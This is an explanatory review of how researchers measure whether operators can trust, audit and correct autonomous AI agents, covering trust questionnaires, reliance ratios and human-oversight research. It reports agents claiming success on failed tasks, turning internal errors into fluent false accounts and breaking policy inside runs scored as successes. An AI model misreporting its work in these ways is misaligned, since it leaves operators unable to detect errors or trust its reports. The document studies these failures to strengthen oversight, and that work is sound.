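# Measuring whether people can trust, audit and correct autonomous agents

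## What is measured, and why task success is not enough

An autonomous agent is a software or robotic system that works towards a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions with little step-by-step instruction. Agents now handle refunds, write and run code, fly drones and analyse data. Developers mostly score agents by task success, the share of tasks completed correctly. Other measurements cover the operator, the person responsible for an agent's work. They include whether operators rely on the agent when they should, can find out what it did, and can fix its mistakes.

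Customer service shows why the second set is useful. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a public test in which agents deal with simulated customers and a program checks whether the right changes were made. In the retail tasks, agents succeeded in 3,134 of 4,029 runs, or 78%. In 47% of the 895 failed runs, the agent's closing message still reported success. For example, a customer might be told that a return request had been submitted when the database held no such request. If every successful run also ended with a message reporting success, about 12% of those messages would be false, and a shop manager who read only the messages would have no easy way to identify them.

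Using another language model to detect false successes helped little. Advani tried five models as judges and scored them by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the best judge reached 0.64. A much simpler program, trained on labelled examples to recognise telltale wording, caught 72% of the false successes by flagging the most suspicious 10% of runs. Half of its flags were false alarms, so a person still has to check the flagged runs.

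The models in those runs date from around the turn of 2026, but the problem persisted. In *RUIBench* (2026), a November test in which coding agents control robots, agents reported completion at the end of 87.5% of failed episodes. Telling the agents about each failed action lowered that only to 81.2%. The agents often already had evidence of the failure. A fresh model, given only the final images that the agent had received, recognised 70% of one agent's false claims and 81% of another's.

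### What a success rate leaves out

Success rate, like accuracy, time and cost, is an automated performance metric, which means a program computes it without observing any operator. These metrics are easy to compute and repeat, and it would be foolish to deploy an agent without them. But averaging them discards a lot of information. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that a mean success rate cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random, or a formatting error from a deleted file.

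Rabanser and colleagues use outcome consistency to measure how predictably an agent fails. They run each task several times and let *p* be the share of runs of that task that succeed. Consistency is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks. Two agents that both score 80% can differ widely on this measure. If one always succeeds on eight tasks in ten and always fails the other two, every *p* is 1 or 0 and its consistency is 1. If the other succeeds four times in five on every task, each term is 0.6² and its consistency is 0.36. An operator can learn not to give the first agent the two tasks it fails, but has to check every result from the second. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, Rabanser and colleagues found that gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

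An agent can also reach a correct end state through a bad procedure. It might skip an authorisation step or invent a company policy on the way to the right refund, and a benchmark that checks only the end state would still give it full marks. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) re-examined runs that a related customer-service benchmark had counted as successes and found violations in 27–78% of them. A language model made most of these judgements, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution, although the model had access to the policy and the correct answers.

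Silent errors are the hardest cases for an operator because no alarm, failed test or visible fault reveals them. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, gave 19 models long series of editing jobs across 52 professional fields. By the end, even the strongest had corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content, with sparse but severe errors. More testing doesn't necessarily reveal such errors. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, studied a personal-assistant system in daily use that had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other checks, and found that its language model still turned internal errors into fluent, plausible text for the user.

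### From doing the work to supervising it

Most agents run a loop. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which the agent observes its surroundings, reasons about what to do, acts, updates its memory and repeats until it meets a stopping condition. One mistake can therefore spread. A date misread at one step becomes an assumption at the next, and a few steps later the agent may have taken an irreversible action based on it.

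Someone who used to buy the museum tickets now supervises an agent that buys them, and can act at three points. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Magentic-UI, an interface for an agent that operates a web browser, offers all three. Before the run, the operator can edit the plan, for example to make the agent prefer the museum's own website to a reseller. During the run, the operator can take over the browser, and must approve consequential actions such as payment. After the run, the operator can check the final answer. A plan is short and easy to read, but it doesn't show the mistakes the agent will make in carrying it out. The operator can catch those by watching the run, but this takes the operator's time. A review afterwards can take as long as the operator likes, but by then the agent has already acted.

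At any of these points, the operator has to notice the problem before they can act on it. A payment prompt protects against buying tickets for the wrong day only if the operator checks the day. To notice problems, operators depend on the trace, the recorded sequence of an agent's inputs, stated reasoning, actions and observed results. The reasoning is "stated" because an agent's account of why it acted may not match what produced the action.

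People check some of an agent's actions more closely than others. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its requests to run a single command. Most single commands are harmless, so the gap doesn't prove that users are careless. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, which found that experienced users approve fewer steps one by one and interrupt the agent more often. They may have learned where to look, but they may also miss more errors in the steps they no longer read. A count of interruptions can't show whether they do, because it leaves out the errors that nobody noticed.

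### Trust, reliance, auditability and recovery

Talk of "trusting AI" tends to conflate an attitude with a behaviour. In their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of accepting the agent's decision, following it, or leaving it unchecked. People usually rely on agents they trust, but workload, time pressure and self-confidence also affect reliance. An operator with 200 approvals waiting may approve an agent's decisions without checking them, even if they distrust the agent.

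Trustworthiness, by contrast, is a property of the agent. Al-Refai and colleagues tie it to how well the agent can anticipate, withstand, recover from and adapt to disturbances while staying within acceptable limits. Calibration is the match between the operator's trust and what the agent can do. We can therefore learn very little from a high trust score alone, because high trust is desirable only if the agent is capable enough to justify it. Researchers also use "calibration" for the match between confidence and accuracy in individual judgements, so a well-calibrated reviewer who is 90% sure of each verdict should be right nine times in ten.

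Poor calibration leads to two kinds of mistakes. Over-reliance means accepting the agent's decision when it is wrong. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to step in after an automated navigation system malfunctioned; the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Under-reliance means rejecting a decision that is right, as when operators in some paper mills refused to use automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Older work uses "misuse" and "disuse" for roughly the same two mistakes.

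Auditability is the degree to which someone can reconstruct and check an agent's decision from the evidence it leaves. People can trust an agent for a long time without it. For example, an agent might prepare a firm's monthly sales figures for two years without complaint, saving only the final spreadsheet. The staff trust it, perhaps rightly. If somebody then disputes the March total, nobody can see which rows the agent dropped. If the total is wrong, engineers would separate the fault (a setting that reads dates in the American order) from the error (sales filed under the wrong month) and the failure (a wrong total in the report). With a good trace, an auditor could work back from the failure to the fault.

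Finding a fault does not repair it. An agent may perfectly log every email it sends to customers, but the mistaken ones will still be in their inboxes. If the earlier state still exists somewhere, such as in a database backup, rollback can restore it. Otherwise, the only option is compensation, a new action that offsets the damage, such as a correction or a refund. It is also possible to repair a fault without finding its cause, as when a firm uses hourly backups to recover from an error that nobody can explain.

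Recovery may come from the agent or from outside. In self-recovery, the agent must fix its own error as well as detect it. Agents in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) repaired only about 49% of the errors that their own checks had correctly exposed. In an intervention, a person or an outside program stops the agent, corrects it or takes over.

### The person left watching

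People suspected that supervising might be the harder job long before there were language models. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial process plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers automate what they can and leave the operator whatever they cannot think how to automate. In practice, the operator has to watch that the automatic system is working and take over when it isn't.

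Taking over manual control is hard because skills fade without use. An expert who has spent years watching may handle the controls like a beginner. Operators mainly have to take over when something unusual has happened, which requires more skill than average. They also lack an up-to-date understanding of what the process is doing. Manual controllers might come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to develop one, but there is no time for this in an emergency.

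Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little was happening. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a plant uses a computer because human judgement isn't good enough, it is also unclear what standard a person should use to check the computer's decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The most successful systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training one.

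The problems of fading knowledge and the lack of a current picture of the system largely apply to people overseeing software agents too. The problem of fine motor timing does not, since correcting a spreadsheet doesn't require it. Failing vigilance is now harder to remedy, because Bainbridge's solution was an automatic alarm, which a silent error doesn't trigger.

Researchers later named two parts of the problem. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion and ignore evidence against it, even when that evidence is correct. An operator makes an error of commission by approving a wrong refund because the agent proposed it, and an error of omission by failing to notice a missing refund because the agent flagged nothing. The out-of-the-loop problem is the drop in performance when someone who has only been monitoring suddenly has to act. Researchers have tested it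 by making automation fail in experiments. Much of the drop comes from losing situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is going on in the system. Automation can also hide a problem as it develops. When an engine lost power on a China Airlines flight, the autopilot compensated by lowering the left wing, and the crew did not see what was wrong. When they disengaged the autopilot, the aircraft rolled to the right and descended steeply.

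Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this tradition to present-day agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that the person using an agent has to pursue a goal and oversee the agent at the same time. The agent produces material faster than anyone can read it and keeps asking for permission, so people stop paying attention to what they approve (approval fatigue). Handing over the work also gives them less practice at the judgement that good review requires. Finally, developers may treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them. That training would reward the confident, skimmable output that tired users approve, which would make the next review worse. Yet laws such as the EU's AI Act depend on effective human oversight.

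This position paper argues from earlier research and includes no experiment of its own. Some of its evidence comes from rather different activities, such as writing essays with a chatbot, and some from developers' own accounts of losing concentration.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They reply that reading an explanation takes the same mental capacity that using agents wears down, and that explanations can inspire unwarranted trust. The second is that better-aligned agents will need no overseer. They reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on human preferences depends on raters who are subject to the same fatigue. The third is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions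 for the user to authorise. That is a real difference in mental load, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt to it.

A later result is consistent with the claim about fatigue. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with its coding agent and swapped one permission request in each session for a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. The testers were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic published these numbers in support of replacing manual approval with its own automated check. The claim that people tire within a session is also much smaller than the claim that they lose skill over months or years. Testing the larger claim would require following the same operators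 over a long period and planting known errors in the agent's work at intervals, a check that Mitchell and colleagues themselves recommend.

Planted errors are one way of turning such claims into numbers. Researchers need others for trust, for the trace and for repair:

| Measurement | What the researcher observes | On whom or what | Typical unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Answers to a questionnaire | Operator | Points on a rating scale |
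| Reliance | Whether the operator accepts right and wrong decisions | Operator working with an agent | % of wrong decisions accepted; % of right ones rejected |
| Calibration | Stated confidence against actual correctness | Operator | Gap in percentage points |
| Auditability | Whether a reader can reconstruct a decision and locate the fault | Trace and its reader | % of failures traced to the right step |
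| Error finding | Errors found, errors missed, false alarms | Operator reviewing a run | % of errors found; minutes |
| Intervention | Whether and how soon the operator steps in, and the result | Operator during a run | Seconds; % of runs rescued |
| Self-recovery | Whether the agent resolves its own error | Agent alone | % of errors resolved |
| Rollback and compensation | How much of the damage someone can reverse or offset | Systems the agent has changed | % of effects restored; time |
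| Automated performance | Final state, time and cost | Agent alone | % of tasks; seconds; money |

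## Measuring trust with questionnaires

Because trust is an attitude, researchers usually measure it by asking people questions. A trust scale is a fixed set of statements, called items, such as "The system is dependable". Each person rates how much each item applies, often from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"), and the researcher averages the ratings. Using several items reduces the effect of misreading any one of them on the score.

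### How researchers build and check a scale

The most widely used scale has 12 items. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998), in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, derived it from people's judgements about words (the journal version appeared in 2000). Seven graduate students in linguistics or English helped them choose 96 words connected with trust or distrust, and another 120 students rated how closely each word was related to trust or distrust. Then 30 people judged how similar 30 of the words were, comparing all 435 pairs. Only ten of these people made their judgements with machines in mind. Jian and colleagues used cluster analysis to group the words that people found similar, then wrote the scale's items from those groups. For example, "deception", "lie" and "phony" became "The system is deceptive".

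No one used the sentences to rate an actual system. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025), an expert review of the scale, gives it 6 out of 13 marks. The reviewers found no definition of trust in the original paper and no test of reliability or validity.

Later researchers have supplied many of the missing tests. One of them is internal consistency, or whether people who agree with one item tend to agree with the others. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha. For *k* items with an average correlation of *r* between them, it is roughly

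α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath and colleagues (2025) gave the 12 items to people who had read descriptions of AI systems and obtained an alpha of 0.94, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.57 between items. Alpha rises with the number of items as well as with their similarity, so a long scale can have a high alpha even if it mixes two different attitudes.

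Factor analysis can separate questionnaire answers into groups. It looks for a small number of hidden variables, called factors, that would explain why some answers rise and fall together. An exploratory analysis searches for the groups, and a confirmatory analysis tests whether a proposed grouping fits new answers.

### Whether distrust is the opposite of trust

Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposites, because words that their students linked strongly to trust scored very low for distrust (a correlation of about −0.95). But this correlation is across words, not people, so it shows that "honesty" and "deception" have opposite meanings. An operator can still trust an agent's database queries while actively distrusting its written summaries.

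Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested the scale on 1,485 Americans. Each person watched one video of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot; in one the system worked well, and in the other it failed badly. Across people, trust and distrust correlated at −0.70, which is strong but far from perfect. A single factor fitted the answers poorly, scoring 0.887 on an index where 0.95 is the usual minimum. Two factors, one for the seven positive items and one for the five negative items, scored 0.952. But the two-factor model still scored 0.103 on a separate measure of misfit, well above the 0.06 limit that the researchers had adopted.

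They recommend reporting two scores and never combining them. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of the field, also warns against the common practice of reversing the negative items and adding them to the positive ones. McGrath and colleagues also found two factors, but still averaged all 12 items because the items were highly consistent.

The two factors may partly reflect grammar, because all the distrust items are negative statements, which people sometimes misread or skim. Both teams acknowledge this possibility. Reporting two scores is still better, since it takes no extra work and readers can combine them later. A single middling score could come from an operator who knows nothing about the agent or from one who trusts it for some jobs and has learned to distrust it for others, and these two operators need different training.

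The scale also counts familiarity as trust. One of its seven trust items is "I am familiar with the system", so an operator who knows an agent well and thinks it useless can score almost a point higher for "trust" than a newcomer with the same opinion of it. In *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found that the original form also pushes ratings upwards.

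### Whether scores respond to quality and predict use

A trust scale should give higher scores to better systems. In the experiment by Scharowski and colleagues, the good chatbot averaged 4.57 for trust and 2.31 for distrust, while the bad one averaged 2.00 for trust and 4.81 for distrust. The results for the car were similar. McGrath and colleagues had 270 people read about a competent or an incompetent system, and another 270 read about one that served its users honestly or one that didn't. Trust in the better and worse systems differed by 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations, a very large effect for psychology.

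However, these tests are easy, because the bad chatbot said that the sky was brown and that 50 was bigger than 5,000. A scale that detects this may still miss the difference between an agent that is right 95% of the time and one that is right 85%, and an operator is more likely to face that choice.

Trust scores should also predict what people do. McGrath and colleagues asked their readers whether they would follow the system's recommendations. Statistical models that included the trust score explained more than 70% of the variation in the answers. But readers gave those answers on another questionnaire straight after the first, and someone who has just written that they trust a system will probably write that they would use it. McGrath and colleagues note this limit and call for tests on actual behaviour.

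They also found that a general tendency to trust machines usually went with higher scores, whereas a tendency to trust other people mostly did not. Researchers who want to separate an agent's effect from its operator's disposition should therefore ask operators, before they see the agent, how much they trust machines in general.

### Shorter and more specialised scales

Twelve questions are too many to ask repeatedly during a task, so McGrath and colleagues chose three of them to form the Short Trust in Automation Scale (S-TIAS). The three items cover how confident people are in the system, how reliable they find it and how far they can trust it. In two further experiments with 182 and 180 people, S-TIAS scores changed with a system's performance and fairness much as scores on the full scale did. The short scale's alpha of 0.97 implies that its items correlate at about 0.92, so they measure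 nearly the same thing. All three are worded positively, so the scale can't measure distrust separately.

Körber's Trust in Automation questionnaire, published in 2019, has 19 items and separates trust from its likely causes. Some items concern the system's competence ("The system works reliably"), and others concern whether the operator could follow events, has used similar systems, or thinks the developers are trustworthy. Only two, "I trust the system" and "I can rely on the system", measure trust itself. Scoring these groups separately, instead of averaging all 19 items, helps show why operators distrust an agent. If they think it is competent but couldn't understand what it was doing, a better display might help more than a better model.

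Körber started with 57 candidate items, cut 40 after an online study, and added two after the analysis. HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) gives the questionnaire 8 of 13 marks. The reviewers credit it with a definition of trust and tests of reliability and validity, but note that nobody had run a second analysis to check how the items were grouped.

TOAST, the Trust of Automated Systems Test, comes from the Institute for Defense Analyses, which evaluates systems for the US military. Four of its nine items are about understanding, such as "I understand the system's limitations", and five are about performance, such as "The system performs consistently". It includes understanding because people can only trust a system appropriately if they know what it can and can't do. But an operator who understands that an agent is bad should mark the understanding items high and the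 performance items low. The combined score would be middling and would hide the operator's justified distrust.

### Emotional trust in language models

People confide in language models and sometimes describe them as friends. Two scales from 2025 test whether this produces emotional trust, separate from a belief that the model is competent.

In *Measuring and Identifying Factors of Individuals' Trust in Large Language Models*, De Duro, Veltri and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,000 Americans and built a six-item scale, TILLMI, from the answers of the 521 who had used large language models. They found two factors, which they called "closeness" and "reliance", the latter meaning a reasoned attitude rather than behaviour. The two factors correlated at 0.94 in the confirmatory analysis, so a person's score on one closely predicts their score on the other.

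The choice of items may explain this. "Closeness" includes spending a lot of time improving one's prompts, which a keen programmer might do without feeling attached to the model. "Reliance" includes always having the last word despite trusting the model's results. De Duro and colleagues also dropped the only item about competence and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) because it was linked to both factors. None of the remaining items for "reliance", the supposedly rational factor, is directly about accuracy.

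Sun, Liu and colleagues found a clearer separation in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025). They tested 72 candidate items on 1,546 people in China and the United States, kept 22, and confirmed the structure on another 1,426 people. Their scale, HAITS, has four factors: affective trust ("AI is my close friend"), competence trust ("The AI is reliable"), benevolence and integrity, and perceived risk. Affective and competence trust correlated at only 0.59. Four of the five risk items are distrust items from the 1998 scale, so the result is further evidence for treating distrust as separate from trust, though the same doubt about negative wording applies.

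Questionnaires can therefore separate emotional trust from competence-based trust if the emotional items are plainly about friendship and warmth. Both surveys were about AI in general, and neither included observations of people supervising an agent. For an operator checking sales figures, the competence and risk items matter most. High scores on the emotional items could still be a useful warning sign with a conversational agent, because warmth towards the agent is no evidence that its figures are right.

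| Scale | Items | What it covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jian and colleagues | 12 | Trust and distrust in a system | Original authors combined both in one score; familiarity counts as trust |
| Körber's questionnaire | 19 | Trust and its likely causes | Only two items on trust itself; two items added after the analysis |
| TOAST | 9 | Self-rated understanding; performance | Informed distrust gives a middling total |
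| S-TIAS | 3 | Confidence, reliability, trust | No separate measure of distrust |
| TILLMI | 6 | Closeness; reasoned trust | The two parts almost coincide |
| HAITS | 22 | Affection, competence, benevolence, risk | Tested on AI in general, not on one agent |

### How trust changes during use

Researchers often give the questionnaire only once, at the end of a session. Suppose two operators both finish with a score of 4. One started at 6 and lost confidence after the agent deleted a file, while the other started at 2 and has come to trust it more. The first may be about to stop using the agent, and the second may be about to stop checking it. Researchers can tell them apart only by collecting ratings repeatedly, starting before the first use.

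The usual account is that trust builds slowly through good experience and drops quickly after a visible error. There is stronger evidence for the drop. *Building Trust in Highly Automated and Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) summarises experiments from the 1990s in which reported trust fell after small faults, even ones that didn't affect overall performance. However, Kraus and colleagues (2019), in *The more you know*, a study of automated driving, wrote that it was still unclear how trust builds up and changes during use.

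An experiment with TOAST illustrates both halves. In *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, Porter and Fealing (2022) recruited 294 people online to sort live cartridges from empty casings in an imaginary factory job. An automated assistant called Helper announced where it would send each box, and the participant could let it proceed or press a key to sort the box by hand. Helper was right 90% of the time for half the participants and 60% of the time for the rest. After each decision, participants saw the points they had earned. They filled in TOAST before training, after up to 60 single decisions, and after a phase in which they had to either hand over or keep four decisions at a time.

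During the single decisions, trust in the 60% Helper fell by about 0.4 standard deviations of the individual changes. Trust in the 90% Helper didn't change significantly, although Porter and Fealing had expected it to rise. Perhaps people expect machines to be nearly perfect, so a 90% success rate doesn't exceed their expectations.

In the final phase, trust fell by a similar amount in both groups (about 0.35 standard deviations), although neither version of Helper had become less accurate. Participants could no longer overrule a single decision, and the penalty for a mistake now ranged from 1 to 100 points. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes, but it does show that trust can fall for reasons unrelated to an agent's accuracy. A researcher who had only the final questionnaire might have blamed the whole loss of trust on Helper's errors.

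Porter and Fealing also tested whether the final scores predicted behaviour, and found a correlation of −0.03. They measured behaviour by how sharply each person switched to manual sorting as the penalties rose, but someone could trust Helper a great deal and still switch sharply when 100 points were at stake. The penalties also came in random order, so some people met the largest ones before they had settled on a strategy. The result is a good reason not to substitute trust scores for observing what operators do, but it doesn't prove that trust scores and behaviour are unrelated.

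### Winning trust back

Trust repair is an attempt to restore trust after an error, for example with an apology, an explanation or a promise to do better. Trust may also recover without repair as the agent gets more things right, so a fair test needs a comparison group. Everyone should see the same error and rate their trust before and after it. The researcher then shows the apology to a randomly chosen half of the participants, shows both groups the same later work, and asks everyone to rate their trust again. If trust falls from 6 to 4 in both groups, then rises to 5.5 with the apology and 5 without it, the apology accounts for half a point of the recovery and the agent's later good work for the other point.

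Porter and Fealing propose a related test that doesn't include an apology. They would add another round of single decisions with no penalties, to see whether trust returns once people can again overrule each decision.

Telling people about an agent's limits in advance may work better than apologising after an error. The 2023 review of automated vehicles cites studies in which people who knew a system's limits trusted it about as much after it made an error as before, because they had already allowed for some errors. Explaining the limits is also more honest. An apology from an agent that still has the same fault may restore trust that the operator was right to lose, and this would look like a success in a trust-repair experiment that reports only how much trust recovered.

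### Whether the trust is deserved

The main objection to all these scales is that a high score doesn't show whether the agent deserves trust. An operator might give 6 out of 7 to an agent that writes confident reports and gets a third of them wrong. Verí (2026) points out in *Beyond AI Literacy*, a review of tests for people who use generative AI, that trust scales record beliefs and judgements, which are not direct evidence that a person can do a task correctly.

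Asking operators whether they understand the agent doesn't solve the problem. Verí pooled three studies that compared people's self-rated AI knowledge with their scores on an objective test. The average correlation was 0.055, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.047 to 0.156. All three studies came from one research programme and dealt with AI in general, so they don't establish how well operators know a particular agent. But they give reason to doubt TOAST's understanding items, because an operator who is confident but mistaken can answer them with a 7.

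The objection is right about a score on its own, such as a company's announcement that users rate its agent 6 out of 7. It is weaker in an experiment where the researcher controls the agent's reliability. If one group works with a version that is 60% reliable and another with one that is 90% reliable, and both give it a 6, then their trust doesn't reflect reliability, and at least one group's trust is misplaced. If the scores differ, as they began to in the first phase of Porter and Fealing's experiment, people are noticing the difference in reliability. Researchers can then use the scale to compare displays, explanations or training by how well each helps people tell the two versions apart.

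Even so, no rating on a seven-point scale corresponds to 90% accuracy, so the comparison can show whether trust moves in the right direction but not whether it has reached the right level.

Helper's errors were also easy to see, because the points appeared after every decision. Operators of real agents often get no such feedback, and may instead receive false reports of success like those Advani found. A researcher studying such agents should vary visible and hidden errors separately. If trust changes only with the visible errors, it reflects how reliable the agent looks.

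## Measuring whether operators rely on the agent at the right times

Researchers need cases with known answers to test whether an operator accepts the agent's good decisions and rejects its bad ones, because a trust score doesn't show this. In the usual experiment, a person judges a case alone, sees the agent's advice, and then gives a final answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on reliance, 20 of which used this design. The systems in these experiments give advice, such as labelling a hotel review as fake, and leave the final decision to the person.

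This design gives two rates that are easy to calculate. The agreement rate is the share of final answers that match the agent's, and the switching rate is the share of answers that people change after seeing the advice. Neither rate depends on who was right, so an operator who follows every recommendation has an agreement rate of 100% even if the agent is usually wrong.

### Two ratios that depend on who was right

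Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two ratios that do take correctness into account. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) measures how often people accept a correction they need:

RAIR = cases where the first judgement was wrong, the advice was right and the final answer was right / all cases where the first judgement was wrong and the advice was right

Relative self-reliance (RSR) measures how often people stick to a right answer when the agent contradicts it:

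RSR = cases where the first judgement was right, the advice was wrong and the final answer was right / all cases where the first judgement was right and the advice was wrong

Both ratios run from 0 to 1, and a perfect operator would score 1 on each. Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the operator and the agent agree from the start, because nobody can tell whose judgement the operator relied on. For example, an operator might think an invoice is genuine, see that the agent agrees, and pay it.

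Suppose an operator checks 200 invoices with an agent's help, and each invoice is either genuine or fraudulent. The results might look like this:

| Operator's first judgement | Agent's advice | Cases | Cases that end right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 130 | 130 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 30 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |
| All cases | | 200 | 168 |

RAIR is 30/40, or 0.75, so the operator accepted most of the corrections they needed. RSR is only 8/20, or 0.40, so when the operator was right and the agent was wrong, the operator usually gave up the right answer.

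Overall accuracy hides this problem because the operator did better with the agent, getting 168 cases right (84%) instead of the 150 (75%) they would have gotten right alone. The agreement rate (91%) and switching rate (21%) don't reveal it either. But the agent alone was right in 170 cases (85%), so the firm would have done slightly better by following it blindly. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person and the agent together are more accurate than either alone, and this pair just misses that standard.

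A second operator might start with the same judgements and also finish with 168 right answers, but accept only 22 of the 40 needed corrections and keep 16 of the 20 right answers. Their RAIR is 0.55 and their RSR is 0.80, so unlike the first operator, they mainly need help recognising when the agent is right. A manager who saw only the two accuracy scores could not tell the operators apart.

Published rates of over-reliance also depend on which cases researchers count. The first operator accepted 22 of the agent's 30 wrong recommendations, or 73%, but in ten of those 30 cases the operator was wrong to begin with. In the 20 cases where the operator started out right, they accepted 12 wrong recommendations, or 60%. The difference is larger for under-reliance. The ten correct recommendations the operator rejected are 6% of all the agent's right answers, but 25% of those given when the operator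 started out wrong. The broader rates are better for estimating how many bad decisions get through, and the narrower ones are better for measuring how the agent affects the operator's judgement. Raees and Papangelis found both approaches in wide use, so a reader comparing two studies has to check the denominators first.

### Weighting the errors by cost

Accuracy treats all mistakes as equally bad, but they seldom are. Suppose each wrong recommendation that an operator follows costs the firm $500 on average, because the agent's mistakes mostly let fraudulent invoices through. Rejecting a right recommendation costs $20, because it usually just delays a genuine payment. The first operator's mistakes then cost 12 × $500 + 10 × $20 = $6,200, and the second's cost 4 × $500 + 18 × $20 = $2,360. If the two prices were the other way round, the first operator would be much cheaper, at $5,240 against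 $9,080. (These totals leave out the ten cases where the operator and the agent were both wrong, which cost the same for both operators.)

In general, the cost of poor reliance is

*aA*(1 − RSR) + *bB*(1 − RAIR),

where *A* is the number of cases in which the operator starts out right and the agent is wrong, *B* is the number in which the operator starts out wrong and the agent is right, and *a* and *b* are the costs of a mistake in each. A firm can therefore estimate what a change in either ratio would be worth. It also needs to know how often each kind of case comes up. With a very accurate agent, *A* is small, and a low RSR may be affordable unless the rare errors are disastrous.

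A small *A* also makes RSR hard to measure. An agent that is right 99% of the time makes about two errors in 200 cases, which is too few for a reliable ratio. Researchers get around this by including more errors than the agent would normally make. Schemmer and colleagues used a program that was right about 86% of the time, but they chose cases so that it was right on only half of those each participant saw. This gives a more precise ratio, but perhaps not the same ratio as in normal use, because people who rarely see an error may stop looking for one.

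### Accepting more advice or judging it better

Schemmer and colleagues tested their ratios on 200 people who had to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half got only the program's verdict, while the other half also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it, a common form of explanation. RAIR was 29.6% without highlights and 38.9% with them. RSR was 71.9% without and 69.5% with, a difference easily explained by chance. Neither group's final accuracy was significantly better than its accuracy before the advice, so neither met the standard for appropriate reliance.

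The two ratios together suggest that people barely distinguished good advice from bad, although Schemmer and colleagues took the 71.9% as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice. Without highlights, people switched to the program's answer in 29.6% of the relevant cases when it was right and in 28.1% when it was wrong. They mostly stuck to their first answer, which produces a high RSR even if they can't recognise wrong advice.

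Adding the two ratios is a quick way to check for this in a yes-or-no task. Someone who switches equally often whether the advice is right or wrong gets a total of 1, however willing they are to switch. The hotel-review groups got 1.01 without highlights and 1.08 with them. The invoice operators got 1.15 and 1.35, so the second was better at telling good advice from bad, though both were equally accurate. Signal detection measures, which a later section covers, separate this ability from a general willingness to accept advice.

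*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a more recent experiment, found a similar pattern. Written explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the system presented its advice. But people overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could again be due to chance. The paper warns against concluding that the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. Such a gain in appropriate decisions is still useful if the agent is usually right, but it does little to protect against the agent's mistakes.

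Raees and Papangelis found better results for methods that make people think before accepting AI advice, or that provide a second opinion. They also point out that 20 of the 22 studies used novices, and about a third used simulated AI. An accountant checking real invoices may make better first judgements than a novice and have more to lose from a mistake.

### Why agents don't fit this design

The design depends on the person having their own view. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) states this assumption explicitly and adds that "it is difficult to conceive of reliance without such assumptions". An operator who asks an agent to reconcile six months of invoices has no answer of their own to compare with the agent's, and would have to do the work they wanted to delegate to get one.

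Requiring a first judgement may also change the behaviour that researchers want to measure. An operator who has written down an answer has a reason to notice that the agent's is different, while one who sees only the agent's answer may never think of another. Experiments that ask for a first judgement may therefore underestimate over-reliance in ordinary use.

Operators also face a different choice. They can approve an action, reject it, interrupt the agent, change its instructions or leave it alone, and they may make dozens of these choices in one task. Some of the agent's steps have no single right answer. Raees and Papangelis note that most reliance measures assume a fixed answer that a person accepts or rejects, and that few studies track how reliance changes with continued use.

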